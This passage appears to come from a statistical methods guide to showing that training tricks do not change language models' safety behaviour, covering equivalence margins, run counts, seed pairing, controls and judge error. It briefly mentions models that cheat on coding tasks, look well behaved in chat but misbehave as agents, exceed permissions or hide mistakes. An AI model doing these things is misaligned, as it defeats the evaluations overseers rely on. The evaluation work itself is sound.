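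This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% error rate.

Across the 12 pairs of models in the sharding test, for example, non-refusals rose by an average of 0.26 points, with a standard deviation of 0.52, so the 90% interval runs from −0.01 to 0.53. If only the three base models count as independent, it runs from −0.19 to 0.71. Either interval would pass with a margin of 1 point, although Chang and colleagues did not set a margin for this average in advance.

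An evaluator can also report the smallest margin that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does, so that readers can apply their own standard. Here that margin would be 0.53 points, or 0.71 on the more cautious calculation.

### Choosing the margin

The margin should depend on what a change would do in practice. A rise of 3 percentage points in compliance, for example, means 30 more harmful answers for every 1,000 harmful requests of the kind tested. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, say there is no universal rule for choosing a margin and advise researchers to state and justify their choice.

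A test proves little if researchers choose its margin after seeing the results. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared the losses of ten pairs of models with different routing designs. Five pairs passed at a margin of 0.02 and all ten at 0.03, so anyone choosing between those margins afterwards could pick whichever conclusion they preferred.

Basing the margin on how noisy the test is would also be risky. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better guide use the smallest effect their study can rule out. In one of their checks, Chang and colleagues allowed refusal rates to differ by 3 points or by the largest difference among three seeds, whichever was larger. On OR-Bench, the limit was 7.6 points. That may be reasonable for checking whether they had reproduced another group's training, but as a safety standard it would be most lenient where the measurement is least reliable.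 The margin should reflect how much harm is acceptable, and the spread between runs should then determine how many runs are needed.

### How many runs the test needs

If the trick truly has no effect, the approximate number of runs needed in each arm (with the trick and without) is

$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta/2})^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs of one recipe, $\alpha$ is the error rate of each one-sided test, and $\beta$ is the chance of failing to show that a harmless trick is harmless. The formula uses $\beta/2$ because a harmless trick can fail either of the two tests. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 80% power ($\beta = 0.2$), the two $z$ values are 1.645 and 1.282.

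Suppose $\sigma$ and $\delta$ are both 3 points. That spread is somewhat larger than the roughly 2 points measured for post-training seeds on jailbreak prompts, which leaves room for noisier tests. The formula gives $2 \times 2.926^2 = 17.1$, or 18 runs per arm. Other combinations give the following numbers:

| Spread between runs | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
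| 1 point | 18 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 points | 69 | 18 | 8 |
| 3 points | 155 | 39 | 18 |

A small real effect makes neutrality harder to show, even if it is within the margin. If the spread and the margin are both 3 points, showing neutrality takes about 28 runs per arm for a trick that truly changes the behaviour by 1 point, and about 112 for one that changes it by 2 points. If only a change for the worse matters, the engineer can use a single one-sided test, which needs about 13 runs per arm when the true effect is zero.

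The formula is unreliable for very small numbers of runs because it assumes the spread is known. With a true spread of 1 point and a margin of 3, it gives two runs per arm, but two runs give such a poor estimate of the spread that the actual power is about 43%. With three runs per arm, the power is a little over 80%.

The greater danger is planning with a wrong estimate of how much results vary between runs. If three pilot runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.5 to 6.3 points. Five or six runs per arm would be a safer minimum, since that is enough if the true standard deviation is about 1.5 points. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports equivalence within 5 points from three runs per condition. The calculation is valid if its assumptions hold, but three runs are too few to check them.

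Adding prompts does not make up for having too few training runs. An engineer who trains five models with the trick and five without, then tests each on 3,000 prompts, has ten trained models to compare, not 30,000 independent results. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes a statistical model that accounts for some questions being harder than others. To test a training trick, the engineer would also need to include variation between runs in the statistical model. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, similarly recommends explicit statistical models that separate the sources of variation.

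### Pairing runs by seed

An engineer can greatly reduce the number of runs by training each model with the trick from the same checkpoint and seed as a model without it. The test then uses the difference within each pair. If the results of paired runs have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of that difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, and the number of pairs needed is

$$n_{\text{pairs}} \approx \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)\,(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta/2})^2}{\delta^2}.$$

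Pairing works well for tricks that change only rounding, because both models see the same examples in the same order. In the sharding test, the standard deviation within pairs was 0.52 points and the spread between seeds was 2.1 points, which implies a correlation of about 0.97 between the two models' scores. A test with a 1-point margin would need about five pairs, allowing for the small sample, compared with 76 runs per arm without pairing.

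Pairing helps much less with length-sorted batching, which changes the order of the training examples even under the same seed. The correlation between paired runs may then be close to zero, and the test may need as many runs as an unpaired one. If the trick affects only DPO, the two models in a pair should at least start from the same SFT model, to remove variation from that stage.

How well pairing works for packing depends on how the software fills the sequences. If it packs each ordinary batch separately, every update still uses the same examples, and pairing should work as well as for any other numerical change. If it searches the whole dataset for examples that fit together, or puts more examples in each update, pairing loses much of its advantage.

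### Cheap checks before full runs

Before paying for full runs, an engineer can look for mistakes with three quicker checks.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities on fixed inputs | Wrong attention masks or position numbers | Faults in the loss or gradient, and effects of data order |
| Gradient for one update | Wrong loss denominators and missing micro-batches | Updates lost to rounding, faults that need several steps, and effects of data order |
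| Loss over a short run | Faults in the optimizer or in communication between processors | Slow changes, late collapses, and changes in behaviour that hardly affect the loss |
| Full runs judged on behaviour | Changes in the behaviours tested | Rare or untested behaviours, and effects in other models or recipes |

**Log-probabilities.** To check packing, the engineer compares each example's log-probabilities when it is processed alone and when it is inside a packed sequence. Both calculations should use 32-bit numbers, because 16-bit numbers require a looser tolerance, which can hide a small fault. Chang and colleagues ran a similar check after converting their base models to another file format. They required the scores from which the model computes its probabilities to agree within 0.001, and the most likely token to match at 99.9% of positions. The largest difference in scores was 0.00042,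 and the most likely token matched at every position.

To compare a single update, the engineer should run the gradient test described under accumulation, which uses one batch with very unequal lengths, then take the optimizer step and compare the stored weights. Equal gradients can still lead to different updates if one version lacks master weights. Exact equality is too strict a standard in ordinary 16-bit training, because even two identical runs can differ after one step.

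**Short loss comparison.** The 50-step check in the sharding test could be improved by using several reference runs and also comparing average losses, which would make a small but steady shift easier to see. The improved check would also record the loss on a fixed set of held-out safety pairs. With length-sorted batching, this loss is more informative than a step-by-step comparison of training losses, because the two runs see different batches. A short run would still have missed the reinforcement-learning failures that appeared only after hundreds of steps.

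Length sorting would pass the first two checks even if it did harm, because neither check tests the order of the data.

### Positive and null controls

A finding of no effect is convincing only if the test would have detected a real one. Researchers can check this with a positive control, a change known to alter the behaviour.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that was subtly harmful. When all the answers were harmful, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model turned down unnecessary resources or influence 84.5% of the time, compared with 96.6% when all were correct. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, two shifted clearly but the overall average did not, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would have missed a change that Kaplan had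 caused deliberately.

For preference tuning, one positive control is to leave out some of the safety data. In *Tulu 3*, removing all of it from SFT lowered the average safety score by about 18 points. A test that detects a change that large could still miss one of 4 points, so the control should produce an effect only slightly larger than the margin. A few pilot runs can show how much data to remove.

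The positive control should fail the equivalence test. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* included a different kind of router whose loss was 0.033 lower than that of the best of the compared designs. The 90% interval for this difference was 0.025 to 0.041, so the router failed the test at margins of 0.02 and 0.03. It would have passed at 0.05, the widest margin in the paper, which suggests that 0.05 was too lenient.

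A null control is a comparison in which the true difference is zero. Kaplan sampled answers from every model twice and compared the two sets. For the behaviour above, the 95% interval excluded zero for 2 of 40 models, the number expected by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), an earlier study of methods for running models faster, included a method that should leave the distribution of answers unchanged. Kaplan used this control to find two software faults that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

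To check how variation between training runs affects an evaluation, an engineer can divide the ordinary runs at random into two groups and analyse them as if one group had used the trick. Sampling one model twice does not test this. Simulating the whole analysis before training anything takes even less compute. The engineer can run the simulation once with no effect and once with an effect of known size, as in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

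### Which behaviours to measure

Refusal rates alone can hide important changes, so a test should cover several behaviours:

- **Refusal of harmful requests**, both plain and disguised by jailbreaks.
- **Over-refusal** of harmless requests that sound dangerous. If a model refuses less of everything, its general readiness to comply has changed. If it refuses fewer harmful requests but as many harmless ones, it has become worse at telling them apart.
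- **Sycophancy**, measured by asking the same question with and without a user's mistaken opinion and counting how often the answer changes.
- **Honesty**, including whether the model admits that it doesn't know something and whether it gives the same answer when it has a reason to mislead.
- **Response length**, which needs no judge and may reveal a change in the weight of short and long examples.
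- **Agentic misconduct**, such as cheating on a task, exceeding permissions or hiding a mistake when the model can use tools.

Chat tests cannot replace agentic tests. Kaplan describes earlier research on a model that had learned to cheat in coding tasks. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made the model look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

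Evaluators should also test reasoning models with reasoning on and off. In Kaplan's study of drift, a Qwen model trained on 75% harmful advice scored 1.2 points worse on self-interest than one trained on correct advice when both reasoned before answering, but 30 points worse with reasoning off.

The number of prompts also limits what a test can detect. With 35 harmful requests, Kaplan could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points. Sampling several answers per prompt helps too. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that random variation in a model's answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions.

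### Changes on individual prompts

An average can stay the same while many individual results change. Singh's study of compression made 1,707 benchmark comparisons between a compressed model and its original. In 145 of them the two models had the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 17% of answers went from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right.

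An evaluator should compare the changes seen with a trick to those between ordinary runs, since answers to some prompts change even without a trick. Sampling only one answer per prompt exaggerates the changes. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, Larsen found that one answer matched the model's most common decision on a prompt only 90% of the time, and even three answers matched it only about 95% of the time. It is better to estimate a refusal rate for each prompt from many answers, then look for groups of prompts whose rates changed together, such as those with one type of jailbreak or one kind of harm.

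Singh also calculates how many questions a compression study needs to show that two particular models are equally accurate within a margin. For a 2-point margin on the knowledge test MMLU, Singh gets 2,164. But the formula uses $z_{1-\beta}$ where Lakens uses $z_{1-\beta/2}$, so 2,164 questions give about 60% power instead of the stated 80%. Reaching 80% takes about 3,000. The calculation also covers only one pair of models, so it doesn't give the number of training runs needed.

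### Rare behaviour

If a harmful behaviour appears in none of $n$ independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (the 95% upper bound, from solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$). After 3,000 trials without the behaviour, the model could still misbehave once in 1,000 attempts, which would mean 1,000 incidents a day at a million daily requests.

Showing that a trick has changed a rare behaviour takes far more trials. To detect an increase from 0.1% to 0.2% with 80% power, an evaluator would need about 23,500 independent answers from each arm. Repeated answers to the same prompt are not fully independent, so the real number is likely higher. Prompts designed to provoke the behaviour usually reduce the number of answers needed, but they don't show how often the behaviour would happen in ordinary use.

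The same limit applies to rare bad models. If all 18 models trained with a trick behave well, the trick could still produce a bad model up to about 15% of the time. Testing with more prompts would not lower that bound, because it depends on the number of training runs. Even if a trick has passed, a developer therefore still has to test the model they plan to release.

### Errors by the judge

Random errors by an automatic judge usually matter less than variation in the models' answers. In Kaplan's study of drift, the judge accounted for 2% to 16% of the noise. Errors that depend on the trick are more serious because testing on more prompts does not remove them.

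Suppose that 70% of a model's answers are refusals and the judge mislabels 37% of those refusals as non-refusals, which is about the error rate the hand labels imply for WildGuard on jailbreaks. If a trick makes refusals wordier and the judge's error rate rises to 42%, the measured non-refusal rate rises by 3.5 percentage points. The model would then fail a test with a 3-point margin even though it has not become more compliant.

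To detect this, people should label answers from both arms without knowing which arm each came from. Estimating the difference between the two error rates to within about 5 points, with a 90% interval, takes roughly 500 refusals from each arm. A second automatic judge can help choose which answers people label. In one audit by Chang and colleagues, WildGuard was right at least 91% of the time when it agreed with Qwen3Guard, but only about 40% when they disagreed. People can therefore label a larger share of the disagreements, as long as the analysis corrects for the uneven sampling. They should still check some of the agreements, because both judges can make the same mistake.

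### Several tests at once

The right correction for multiple tests depends on the claim. If a trick must pass on all six behaviours to count as neutral, each test can stay at the 5% level, because one failure blocks the claim. However, requiring six passes lowers power. If each test has an 80% chance of passing a harmless trick and the tests are independent, the trick will pass all six only 26% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 28 runs per arm instead of 18 when the spread equals the margin. It would take fewer than 28 if the behaviours tend to change together.

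If the evaluator instead reports a separate verdict for each behaviour, every extra test adds a chance of wrongly declaring a trick neutral. The Holm correction, which *NOLLI* uses for its 12 models, controls this risk by requiring stronger evidence when there are more tests. Searches for harm also need a correction, because with 20 independent tests at the 5% level, a harmless trick would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. The evaluator can treat an unexpected difference as provisional and test it again on new runs.

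### What a full test costs

Training takes most of the compute. For the one-billion-parameter models of Chang and colleagues, SFT and DPO took about 30 GPU-hours per model, while generating and judging 20 answers to each of 6,226 prompts took less than 2. A test with 18 runs per arm would therefore take about 1,140 GPU-hours, and one with five pairs about 320. Measuring more behaviours on the same models adds little compute for chat tests, but agentic tests can take much longer.

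Engineers can save computation by comparing several tricks with the same group of ordinary runs. With 18 runs per arm, testing three tricks separately takes 108 models, but sharing the ordinary runs reduces that to 72. If a trick affects only DPO, reusing SFT models saves more. Engineers can train six SFT models and start six DPO runs from each, three with the trick and three without, which reduces the total to about 630 GPU-hours.

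Few developers could afford 36 training runs of a very large model. They could instead run the full test on a smaller model with the same software and data, then train a few pairs at the larger size and report the resulting interval, even if it is too wide to show that the trick is neutral. This approach would catch a large effect but could miss a small one that appears only at the larger size.
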